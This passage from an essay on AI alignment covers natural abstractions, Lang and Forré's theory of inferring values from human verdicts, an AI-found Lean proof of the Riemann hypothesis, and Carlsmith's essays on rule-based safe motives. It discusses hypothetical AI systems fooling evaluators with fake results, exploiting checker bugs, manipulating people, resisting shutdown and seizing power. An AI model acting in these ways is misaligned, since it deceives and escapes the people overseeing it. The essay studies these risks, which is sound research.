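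A second difficulty is that the guarantee covers only situations that both minds consider possible, and its approximate version is an average over those situations. In the example of Carol's coin, the median is practically certain if the coin's bias is 0.7, but a full bit of uncertainty remains if the coin is exactly fair. A factory that set out to make perfectly fair coins would produce only the bad cases, although the average uncertainty under Carol's original beliefs would still be about 0.04 bits. A strong search for good plans may do something similar, because it looks for outcomes that rarely happen otherwise. If Alice and Bob both give a situation a probability of one in a million, it adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average error for any yes-or-no concept, so the translation could be completely wrong in that situation and still look excellent overall.

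Strong optimization can also break redundancy. "Mother" lost its redundancy when the woman who provided the egg was no longer always the woman who gave birth. The same could happen to free choice of work. Suppose that surveys and resignation rates each divide towns into two equal groups, those where people choose their work freely and those where they don't. If the two measures agree on 99 towns in 100, knowing one leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. If the schools under plan D teach everyone to feel free, the measures might agree on only 60. The uncertainty would then be 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, and "free choice" would no longer be one thing that both measures reflect.

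Losing mediation is less serious. Suppose a machine arranged the molecules of a gas so that two distant regions stored the same secret message. You could still read the temperature from either region, and an AI that could explain what the regions had in common could still determine the temperature. But temperature would no longer account for everything the regions shared. People's wants about temperature would still carry over, though they might also care about the message if they knew it was there.

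One possible response is to limit the AI's search to plans that keep important human concepts intact, so that the different signs of free choice still agree. The means could be as strange as necessary, as long as people could still describe the results in their own terms. This would allow the malaria cure but might exclude plan D and perhaps other plans that people would have come to prefer.

### Natural things and less natural values

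Even a perfect translation of people's concepts would not show how much they value each thing. Wentworth later explained that his 2020 estimate of about 70%, mentioned earlier in connection with alignment by default, concerned the natural abstraction hypothesis and the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, rather than human values as a whole. He had since become more confident that these inputs are natural, and put the probability at 85% or more. He was less certain whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

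Two people can share the concept of liberty well enough to argue about it at length, yet disagree about why it matters and how much security they would give up for it. In the notation from Lang and Forré, natural abstractions could help an AI find λ, the extent to which a plan actually provides each thing, without giving it the weights R. Two citizens could agree with the AI about how much security and free choice plan D provides, and still disagree about the plan because they weigh the two differently.

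Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest that even crude alignment methods might work if human values were themselves natural and most AI systems learned them. If the underlying concepts were natural but the values were not, they think researchers would still have a much better chance of understanding what goes on inside AI systems. If AI systems shared neither our values nor our concepts, developers might have to put more effort into making them use human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth similarly expects faithful translations of most human concepts to be fairly short if the natural abstraction hypothesis basically holds.

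### Looking like a tree and being one

Even for trees, an AI might learn the concept of what people think is a tree rather than what actually is one. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the AI researcher Leo Gao considers a system that predicts what people will do when they look at trees. The system needs a model of how people decide whether something is a tree. A good enough fake can fool people, and the system will predict their behaviour better if it knows which fakes do. It doesn't need the concept of what is actually a tree to make these predictions.

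Gao accepts that people are trying to refer to real trees, since they would correct their judgments after studying biology, for instance. We could define a real tree as whatever they would call a tree at the end of that process, but the process might never settle, might settle on the wrong answer, or might take far too long. Those final judgments would also be much less useful for predicting what people do now. An AI searching for outcomes that satisfy the concept it learned from predicting people would then have the same weakness as one trained on human approval. Gao compares the result to filling the universe with pictures of smiling humans.

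Telling the system in plain English that you mean the actual thing doesn't help. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates a scene molecule by molecule. The person may understand that you want to know what is actually there, but still has to find it among the molecules. An AI whose model of the world is very different from ours would have the same problem.

Gao's critics replied that a system with the ordinary, fallible human concept might still be honest and willing to accept correction, and could help people build a better successor. Gao thought this plausible, but was concerned with systems far beyond human ability. The critics also argued that AI systems will eventually act in the real world while people give them feedback, so a system would have to learn how human words connect to real objects to get approval for cutting down a tree. Gao answered that such a system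 could cut down the tree, put a papier-mâché one in its place and fool the same people.

Much of Gao's remaining optimism comes from the possibility that the concept "actually a tree" is useful to the AI for its own purposes. If it is, connecting the human word to the AI's concept could become the easier solution once people give good enough feedback. But Gao expects the AI's concepts to move further from human ones as it becomes more capable.

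Under the theorem, the concepts of being a tree and looking like a tree could both carry over to an AI, because they help explain different observations. If X₁ and X₂ are an object's leaves and roots, being a tree helps explain what they have in common. A papier-mâché copy isn't a tree in this sense because it has no living roots. If X₁ and X₂ are two people's opinions of an object they are both looking at, what the opinions have in common is whether it looks like a tree. An AI that predicts both forests and people has reason to learn both concepts. The theorem doesn't determine which concept a person's wants are about, though people who ask for trees clearly want real ones.

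Gao's objection is therefore weaker for trees than for something like fairness. An AI that ignored human opinion would still need the concept of a tree to predict how seeds grow. It is much less clear why it would need the concept of fairness, except to predict what people say and do. If nothing else depends on whether an economy is fair, the AI has no separate reason to learn what "actually fair" means.

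An AI can also have the right concept without caring about it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that an AI that pursues human goals must connect its own goals to its version of the human concepts. Tracking "quoted human concepts", as an anthropologist might record a belief without sharing it, would not be enough.

### Gaps in the theory

The 2025 theorem answers only part of Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique, which appeared two years earlier. They objected that many of the earlier results held only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas people mostly care about things at ordinary distances. The speed of a turning gear, for example, matters to somebody standing beside it but makes no difference in another galaxy. The new theorem largely avoids this objection because it applies to two finite observables and allows for small errors.

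The critics also object that what counts as natural depends on how we divide the world into parts, and this objection still applies. Suppose two particles are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. You can learn which side they are on from either particle, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could describe the same pair by the position of its centre and the distance between the particles. In the critics' example, these two quantities share no information, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions over others, because things directly affect only what is near them. The critics were not convinced, since physicists routinely use centres of mass. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division.

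Whether security is a natural abstraction in an economy could depend on how the economy is divided into parts. It might be natural if the parts are two towns in the same year, because both depend on the same laws and banks. If the parts are the lives of one generation and the next, there may be no single level of security that both reveal.

The theory also leaves out how hard a translation is to carry out. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, so the original is a function of it, but nobody can calculate that function in practice. Similarly, even if A is a function of B, it may be practically impossible to calculate A from B. An AI's model might fully determine whether people are free under plan D while neither people nor the AI could extract the answer. Wentworth agreed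 that this was a gap and said in 2023 that it had become his main focus.

The theory also doesn't single out individual concepts. A mind could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or a mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. Either part of the gear would reveal the mixture too. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the mathematics describes everything the parts share as a whole, and doesn't explain why minds would divide it into the concepts we recognize.

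No theorem shows that real minds will use natural latents, which is perhaps the most important gap. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how two parts are connected, so it should suit a system with limited memory. It is also the largest summary that can be read from either part alone, so it should be useful to a system that can't rely on any one input. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) approaches the question by treating models of the world as transducers, abstract machines that convert input sequences into output sequences. It examines whether different machines that produce the same behaviour share some structure. If they do, that would be some reason to expect systems trained on similar data to develop similar internal models.

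Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these problems. It also lists related theories, such as Sam Eisenstat's "condensation". Other critics reject the basic idea. *Abstractions are not Natural*, for example, denies that concepts are natural independently of who uses them.

Wentworth doesn't expect every word to have a natural meaning. In AXRP's interview, he calls a whale an edge case because it shares many properties with both fish and mammals, but says such cases don't stop "fish" from being a useful concept. He would be more concerned about a word that regularly confuses people because each person means something slightly different by it. "Fairness" arguably causes this confusion often. He also notes that the theory can't yet handle mathematical concepts, which seem as natural as any.

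*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that the theory's standard examples are too easy. Wentworth and Lorell often discuss gases, dogs, coins and trees, but very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, which matter far more for what people want from AI. The post proposes carefully testing the mathematics on a list of concepts that starts with balls, oranges and a container of gas, moves on to dogs, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. The list is a plan for future work, so nobody yet knows how well the mathematics will handle the harder concepts.

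Readers also suggested some difficult cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Whether someone can sit on an object depends on the shape and habits of the human body, though an AI that deals with people would have good reason to learn about those.

Another reader suggested honesty, with an example similar to Conitzer's ants. An ant trap makes ants think the poison they carry home is food, but we wouldn't normally call the person who set it dishonest. The reader thought this was because honesty applies to communication, and people don't see themselves as communicating with ants. A superintelligent AI might learn this concept perfectly and conclude that it doesn't apply to its dealings with humans. A third reader thought that the word "dishonest" already includes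 the judgment that an act is bad, which is why people hesitate to use it for an ambush in war. If that is right, an AI can't fully learn the concept without also learning what people consider bad.

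## The view that only some wants need to reach beyond human evaluation

Concepts such as honesty and fairness are hard to extend to outcomes that nobody can imagine, but many superhuman tasks don't require this. Someone who asks for a proof of a theorem or a lighter battery knows what would count as success and only lacks a way to achieve it. On this view, the thirty-year economic plan is not typical of most of what people will ask AI systems to do.

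Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has defended a related claim about safety in two long essays. He argues that to avoid catastrophe a system may need only a few fairly clear concepts, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown, rather than a complete account of what people want. These concepts have to work only in the situations the system actually encounters.

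### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any number s above 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and every further negative even number. According to the hypothesis, wherever else it equals zero, the real part of s is ½. The positions of these zeros control how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula.

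On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The mathematician Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory check the steps by hand, but there are so many that they use a computer.

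The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six checkers accepted it.

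Nobody understands the proof yet. Alpöge released no readable paper with it, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen steps that it doesn't prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

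A person would almost certainly never have written these 17 million lines, so neither would a system that copied people. Their value is still definite, because a proof either establishes the statement or doesn't. As with the 517-move chess win, the definition of success doesn't depend on anyone's understanding, and nobody had to infer it from human behaviour.

But mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. They also hope to learn why the theorem is true and to use the ideas elsewhere. No checker tests for that, and the first version did badly by that standard. Even in mathematics, people can state exactly only part of what they want.

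### What people still have to judge

A checker can verify that code proves a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they had in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The code makes this claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false.

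This mistake can cause problems even though no proof of a false statement should pass the checker. If someone asks an AI system to settle the question either way, the system could refute the formal statement in one line, and the checker would accept the refutation. The answer would be correct, but the person would learn nothing from it about Fermat's theorem.

Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis is about as short. Its claim about real parts has two conditions, which exclude the negative even numbers and the number 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each condition excludes. Without the condition on negative even numbers, s = −2 would be a counterexample.

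The condition that s is not 1 was missing from the first formal statement that its author announced. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and as a side effect Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) a meaningless value of about −0.98. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the danger. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, note that if this value had happened to be 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. The omission made no difference in the end, but an expert came close to getting one line wrong about a function he knew extremely well.

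To trust the proof, a reader has to read about twenty lines instead of 17 million, and trust Mathlib's definitions, which experts have vetted. Other statements are much longer. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. Presumably this counts as evidence because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

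OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code states something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the main theorem. The human evaluation limit can therefore apply to the statement of a task as well as to its solution, although the statement is usually far easier to check.

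People also have to trust the checker, and a strong search could in principle exploit any flaw in it. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to accept or reject every proof. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs, so people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Wentworth's argument about strong search requires a measure of success that is accurate everywhere, even on solutions nobody has thought of. People can come very close to this in mathematics because the rules of logic are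 short and exact.

### Measurable designs and open-ended plans

Most tasks have no checker this good, but engineers can measure things that they don't understand. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a battery cell that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's cells, survives 2,000 charges and doesn't burn when punctured. Even if no chemist understands the chemistry, the company can still build some cells, weigh them, charge them 2,000 times and drive nails through them.

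Measurement leaves gaps that a proof checker doesn't. If none of 3,000 punctured cells burns, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would. This may not be good enough for a product that sells in the millions. The tests also miss any property that nobody thought to measure, such as a poisonous gas that the cells release after fifteen years in a landfill. But a battery affects a fairly limited set of things, and people know roughly what they want from one, so engineers can hope to list nearly everything that matters and add to the list as they learn.

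A plan to make as much money as possible over ten years could affect suppliers, rivals, laws, elections and what people believe. Any of these effects might matter more than the money, and no list of measurements would cover them all. The plan would also change the people who would have to write the list, which makes the problem worse.

A clear aim also doesn't settle how a system should pursue it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't hurt anyone, but a system searching for one could break into other people's computers to get more processing power. So even a system with a perfectly clear task needs limits on its conduct, and those limits have to be stated in human concepts that are less exact than the rules of logic.

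### Rejecting harmful actions instead of choosing the best world

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods can't produce a superintelligent system with safe enough motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the first of Carlsmith's two essays, is largely a reply to them. In his reconstruction, they start from the claim that training rewards behaviour, which a tangle of strange drives can produce just as well as good motives can. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had many descendants, but it gave them a liking for sex and certain tastes. Once people had the technology, they invented condoms and ice cream. A superintelligent system would likewise have many options that its training never included. The world it liked best would be close to worthless for humans, and it would be powerful enough to take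 control and create it.

A nearly correct goal might not be good enough. Suppose the value of a future is a × b, where a is the amount of happiness in it and b is the amount of freedom, and a system's goal leaves out b. If happiness and freedom usually rise and fall together, the goal ranks everyday choices correctly. But suppose the system has 100 units of resources to divide between the two. An equal split would give the highest value, 50 × 50 = 2,500, but the system puts everything into happiness, which gives 100 × 0 = 0.

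Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong goals lead to terrible results when a powerful system pursues them without limit over the long term. He replies that developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. These refusals depend on the action itself rather than its consequences. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. Similarly, the system should follow today's instructions even if its operators will then shut it down, which would prevent it from following later ones.

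He thinks motives of this kind can tolerate more error, and compares refusing harmful actions to labelling photographs with an image classifier. Classifiers recognize cats in a partly inhuman way, as their mistakes on altered pictures show, but they still label most new photographs of cats correctly. Producing the most cat-like image possible would probably require a much more accurate concept of a cat, because the search for that image would exploit any errors in the concept.

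Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is safe as long as the two concepts match in the unfamiliar cases where a lie could give it power. If they differ only elsewhere, it may just do something odd. Two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples too, and it is reasonable to trust both. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that small errors in such a concept usually lead to takeover attempts, though this doesn't show that they won't. He agrees that an alien concept makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on powerful systems with strange motives.

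Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe the concepts in a system's motives. By his definition, a machine that wanted only to make paperclips, in exactly the human sense of "paperclip", would have human-like motives, although no person wants only that. His position therefore allows very inhuman solutions to a task. Only the concepts the system uses to reject actions need to be close to human ones.

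### The nearest harmful route that the rules permit

Refusing harmful actions is harder for a system that also pursues a demanding goal. Carlsmith accepts that people will want such systems, for example to make a lot of money without breaking the law. The better a system is at finding ways to make money, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that doesn't count as breaking the rules. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbor* problem. A system that won't lie may still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, or it may build a second system to lie for it if it doesn't object to others lying.

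This problem can arise without alien motives. A system with completely human scruples might find a way to take power that its scruples allow, if it has enough options. The risk depends on how hard the system searches and how many harmful options it has.

Suppose a rule catches 999 out of every 1,000 harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If a system comes across five harmful plans, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one gets past the rule. If it comes across 5,000, the chance is over 99%. A system that picks the most profitable permitted plan may well then choose one that the rule missed.

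The same rule can therefore be good enough for one system and useless for another. In the second essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that a concept needs to withstand only the optimization that a system applies to it. He is responding to Yudkowsky's argument that nobody could build a true paperclip maximizer, because an extreme search would find borderline objects that the machine counts as paperclips and people don't. If the machine had to ask people, it would find borderline cases of asking. Carlsmith agrees that extreme optimization causes these problems, but says a system that follows instructions need not apply it. It also helps if the system only has to be honest enough, because trying to be as honest as possible puts direct pressure on its concept of honesty.

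Developers can reduce the pressure by limiting what a system can do, which leaves it with fewer harmful options. They also have to decide how much weight to give a rule. If they give it too little, a valuable enough goal will override it. If a rule against lying is absolute, even a tiny chance that a statement will turn out to be a lie may dominate the system's decisions. Carlsmith recommends a large but finite weight.

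A superhuman task puts pressure on these rough rules of conduct mainly when breaking them would help with the task. Deceiving people can help a business plan a great deal, but it can't make a proof valid or get an invalid one past a good checker. The rules may therefore be most likely to hold in tasks with the clearest aims.

Some readers of the first essay were not convinced. One argued that Carlsmith sets a system's planning against its rules, whereas researchers originally used *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, for systems without this conflict. This reader would rather give the system the main goal of keeping its operators in control, so that its planning supports safety. The reader also doubted that training would instill rules of conduct very deeply, because people follow norms partly out of concern for what sort of person they are, while AI training mostly rewards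 results.

Carlsmith and a reader also disagreed about how to interpret the good behaviour of current models. Carlsmith argues that if bad behaviour is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in new situations should count as evidence that it is easier. The reader replied that a system that cares only about reward would also behave well while it couldn't escape its controls. If that is right, good behaviour is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, because we would see it whether or not the current system cared only about reward.

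The disagreement is sharper for superhuman tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't train systems on such tasks directly, so the systems will have to behave well in situations very unlike their training. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to keep training on the real tasks by using other AI systems to help judge the work, which would make the change from training to use much smaller.

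### Extending a concept is a kind of philosophy

Even if a system needs only a few concepts, it will sometimes have to apply them to new cases. In his second essay, Carlsmith points out that this is much of what philosophers do. For example, they propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then consider someone who learns the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. The belief is true and justified, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers then change the theory or reconsider the intuition until the two fit together, a state they call *reflective equilibrium*.

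There may be no single correct way to extend our values. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, and even people with the same values could extend them differently. He suggests that we may still care about extending them in our own way, even if we can't say what that way is and it isn't objectively better than the others. This is why he describes the philosophy he wants AI systems to do as "human-like" rather than just "correct". Teaching AI systems to do it may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics.

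This concedes a lot to those who think human wants are undefined in unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith answers that most of these cases don't threaten a catastrophe. A system doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize that it shouldn't kill everyone or secretly copy itself to other computers. When it is unsure about something else, it can often ask. People also often make philosophical mistakes, about whether a remark was dishonest or whether eating meat is wrong, and can usually correct them later. He mainly worries about mistakes that put humanity permanently on the wrong path.

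Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. But the pattern is a borderline case because it lacks much of what makes living things valuable, so the answer may not matter much.

That works for the pattern but not for every unfamiliar case. If one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, which of them is the mother can matter enormously to both. Under plan D, the strange economic plan that works, citizens might care just as much about whether they still choose their work freely.

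### Manipulation

Carlsmith's own example of a hard case is manipulation. People care a great deal about not being manipulated, and he thinks AI systems systematically manipulating humanity could be an existential catastrophe. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional speeches, advertising and tactful advice are harder to judge. A superhuman system could predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser. Everything it said would influence them in ways it could foresee, so even a system that wanted to respect their independence would constantly have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

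The system often couldn't settle the question by asking people. There may be no time, or the situation may be too complicated to explain, as in Carlsmith's imagined interaction involving a million bots and an extremely complex data structure. The explanation could also itself be manipulative, because the system might know that people's answer depends on how it describes the situation.

Suppose a superhuman adviser can explain plan D to the citizens in two ways, both accurate. The adviser knows in advance that 70% of them will approve if it begins with the additional security, but only 35% will if it begins with how the schools shape children's ambitions. It could give both explanations, but one would have to come first. The citizens' verdict J depends on the adviser's choice, so the adviser can't use J to find out which choice was right.

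A developer could allow only explanations that an honest human expert might plausibly give. Requiring human-like outputs would rule out the million bots and partly make up for a concept that nobody knows how to extend. But an honest expert might give either explanation of plan D, so an adviser that can predict the result could still steer the vote by choosing between them. To avoid this, it would have to choose without considering how people will vote, which is difficult because explaining something clearly also depends on predicting how people will react.

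Manipulation is also hard to separate from other questions. Plan D's schools shape what a generation wants, so whether the plan manipulates people is part of whether it is a good plan. The same is true of any plan that changes what people later approve of.

Carlsmith would like to put off the most delicate philosophical questions. Developers would first build systems that reliably don't seize power, then use them to study how to make later systems more human-like in their concepts and reasoning. Decisions about settling space, for example, might wait until then. Developers would have to address manipulation sooner, because the systems that help with this research would already be able to manipulate the researchers. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, one reader called a world facing this problem "absurdly dangerous" and wondered whether Carlsmith thought a pause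 in AI development would be better but impossible.

### Whether AI systems will be good at philosophy

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do human-like philosophy. A superintelligent system would know how people would extend their concept of manipulation if they thought about it carefully. The bigger problem is getting it to reason that way when it acts. He proposes training systems on excellent human examples, using people's ability to judge arguments they couldn't have come up with, and studying what conclusions systems reach when they reflect on their own principles. He admits that philosophy may be especially difficult to evaluate, since events don't eventually prove an ethical theory right or wrong as they do a forecast.

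Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, thinks Carlsmith underestimates the difficulty. In a comment on the essay, Dai doubts that current methods can overcome slow, expensive human feedback and the lack of any reliable standard of correctness. Unlike a formal proof, a philosophical argument can't be verified by a checker, and a faulty one can be just as persuasive as a good one. Dai thinks AI systems might surpass people in most areas while their philosophy stays weak or distorted, and by then it could be too late to stop. They might also seem competent without having learned everything important about how people do philosophy.

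Dai also doubts that human evaluations are safe when a superhuman system optimizes for them. This is the gap between J and V described earlier, and Carlsmith's proposals to train on human judgments of philosophy would be vulnerable to it. Dai is underwhelmed so far by the results of using AI systems to help people judge other systems, and expects philosophy to cause extra problems for such methods. Carlsmith partly agrees about the timing, saying that developing philosophical ability early enough may take deliberate work, even if it would eventually come by default.

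Dai's remaining objection is to the idea of a human way of doing philosophy. People disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of their methods and conclusions must be wrong. Developers could teach AI systems their own tradition, imposing it on everyone else without consent, or try to reproduce the whole range of human philosophy, errors included. Dai rejects both options and any compromise between them. Carlsmith recognizes that people might extend the same concept differently, but treats the question of whose philosophy to use like the question of whom an AI should be aligned with, and leaves both open.

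Questions about manipulation may be harder to leave open than questions about proof. A mathematician can choose which statement to have proved without consulting anyone, and the result doesn't impose a view of proof on other people. A system that talks to a billion people has to act on some view of manipulation in every conversation, including those with people who would reject that view.

Dai later added that there might be a narrow way out. If AI systems realized they were bad at philosophy and understood how dangerous that was, this could lead to a pause in AI development. Dai expects them to lack this strategic judgment too, though it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

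## Whether judgments people can make settle the cases they cannot judge

When nobody can check or measure a solution, an AI system has to work out its value from people's verdicts on simpler cases. Lang and Forré prove that these verdicts can be enough, even when some are mistaken, if the system knows what people believed when they gave them. It can't learn those beliefs just by watching people, however closely.

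### Valuing a design that nobody can inspect

In Lang and Forré's formulas, given earlier with the robot hand, the true value V and the person's verdict J use the same weights R on a list of features. V uses the features' true strengths, λ, which make up the person's ontology, while J uses their believed strengths, ε. The developer knows the list, both sets of strengths and the verdicts, and wants to find V.

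Suppose people care about two features of a machine, its benefit and a hidden harm. A unit of benefit is worth 3, and a unit of harm has an unknown weight w. An AI system proposes a design with 5 units of benefit and 1 of harm, which is too complicated for anyone to inspect. The design is worth 15 + w. If people have only ever judged harmless designs, w has never affected their judgments, so it could be −10, which makes the design worth 5, or −100, which makes it worth −85.

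Now people judge one simple design that they believe has the features (1, 1), and give it a score of −7. Then 3 + w = −7, so w is −10 and the complicated design is worth 5. The system can also get this value without working out the weights. The features (5, 1) are the sum of one (1, 1) and four harmless (1, 0)s, so the value is −7 + 4 × 3 = 5.

Lang and Forré call the uncertainty that remains after all the verdicts the *ambiguity*. To find it, take every change to the weights that would leave all the verdicts the same, and work out how it would change the true values. In symbols,

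ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ W).

E turns weights into verdicts, and Λ turns weights into true values. The kernel ker(E) contains the changes to the weights that leave every verdict the same, and W contains the weights that the developer has not ruled out in advance. When people have judged only harmless designs, any change to w is in the kernel. After the −7 verdict, no change to w is in the kernel, so the ambiguity is zero and the model is *complete*.

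A model is always complete if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of features that people believed they saw in cases they judged. This condition is also necessary if we have no prior knowledge of how much people value each feature. Prior knowledge can replace some judgments. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, scores stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitably varied stories are enough to find the weight she gives each feature, and three are enough if we already know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

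Mistaken verdicts need not distort a system's valuations if the system can account for what people missed. Suppose people do look at the (5, 1) design, miss the harm and give it 15. A system that treats the 15 as a verdict on everything in the design will give harm a weight of 0, which conflicts with the −10 from the simple design. If it compromises on −5, it will value the design at 10, twice what it is worth. A system with the information that people missed the harm will treat the 15 as a verdict on (5, 0), which fits exactly, and keep the −10.

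Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who checks four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. A value function that rewards security holes then fits all the evaluator's judgments. Adding a piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the earlier piece. So people don't have to be able to judge a superhuman solution, but they need to have recognised each thing that matters about it in at least one case simple enough for them.

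### What the developer has to know already

The score of −7 implies a weight of −10 for harm only if people believed there was one unit of harm. If they believed there were two, the weight is −5 and the complicated design is worth 10. If they believed there was half a unit, the weight is −20 and the design is worth −5.

People's beliefs about what an AI agent can do are hard to determine, even in simple experiments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming changed people's preferences about an agent's behaviour, which suggests that those preferences depended on what people thought the agent could do.

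Value must also be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose harm matters more or less in a more beneficial design, which adds a term c × benefit × harm. From the simple design, the developer can then learn only that w + c = −10, and the complicated design is worth 5 + 4c. If c is −2, the complicated design is worth −3 instead of 5. The developer could add the product as a third feature, but somebody would have to realise that it was needed, and people would have to judge another suitable case.

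The theorem also requires exact verdicts. If people score the simple design −6 instead of −7, the weight of harm becomes −9 and the complicated design seems to be worth 6, which is a small error. But the same mistake raises the calculated value of a design with 500 units of benefit and 100 of harm from 500 to 600. A strong search would make this worse, because it would favour the designs whose scores the mistake inflates. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate models to future work.

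### Considerations that are not on the list

Suppose the complicated design has another property that nobody has thought of, but that people would care about if they understood it. With only benefit and harm on the list, the calculation still gives a value of exactly 5 and an ambiguity of zero, so the developer gets no warning. If somebody adds the property to the list with a weight of u, the design becomes (5, 1, 1) and its value becomes 5 + u. Every case that people have judged has a 0 in the third place, and no combination of those cases can produce a 1 there, so u could be anything.

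Plan D, the strange economic plan that works, may be like this. If nobody has a name for its institutions yet, no citizen can have believed that a reform they judged contained those institutions.

If citizens would care about a new institution only for its effects on things they already value, such as health and security, a system could evaluate it by forecasting those effects, much as de Font-Reaulx suggests. This method would fail if people came to love or hate the institution for its own sake.

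An old feature can also turn out to be two. Suppose free choice of work has a weight of 4, and that in every economy citizens have judged, people who were not forced into their jobs had also not been trained to want them. The citizens' judgments then show only that the weights of freedom from force and freedom from training add up to 4. Plan D provides the first but not the second, so this part of it could be worth 4, 0 or any other number. Since Lang and Forré allow the judged cases to be simulations, developers could describe a small imaginary school that trains children to want certain jobs and ask citizens to judge it. If the citizens already have a view, their answers would reveal the missing weight. If they have none, they would be forming one as they answered, and the algebra would be the same in both cases.

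### Using a machine's features instead

Nobody has listed every feature people care about. Lang and Forré show that a developer can sometimes use a different list, as long as the resulting model *covers* the true one. It does so if, for any weights a person might put on the human list, some weights on the other list produce the same verdicts and the same true values. If the covering model is also complete, it gives the right value for everything.

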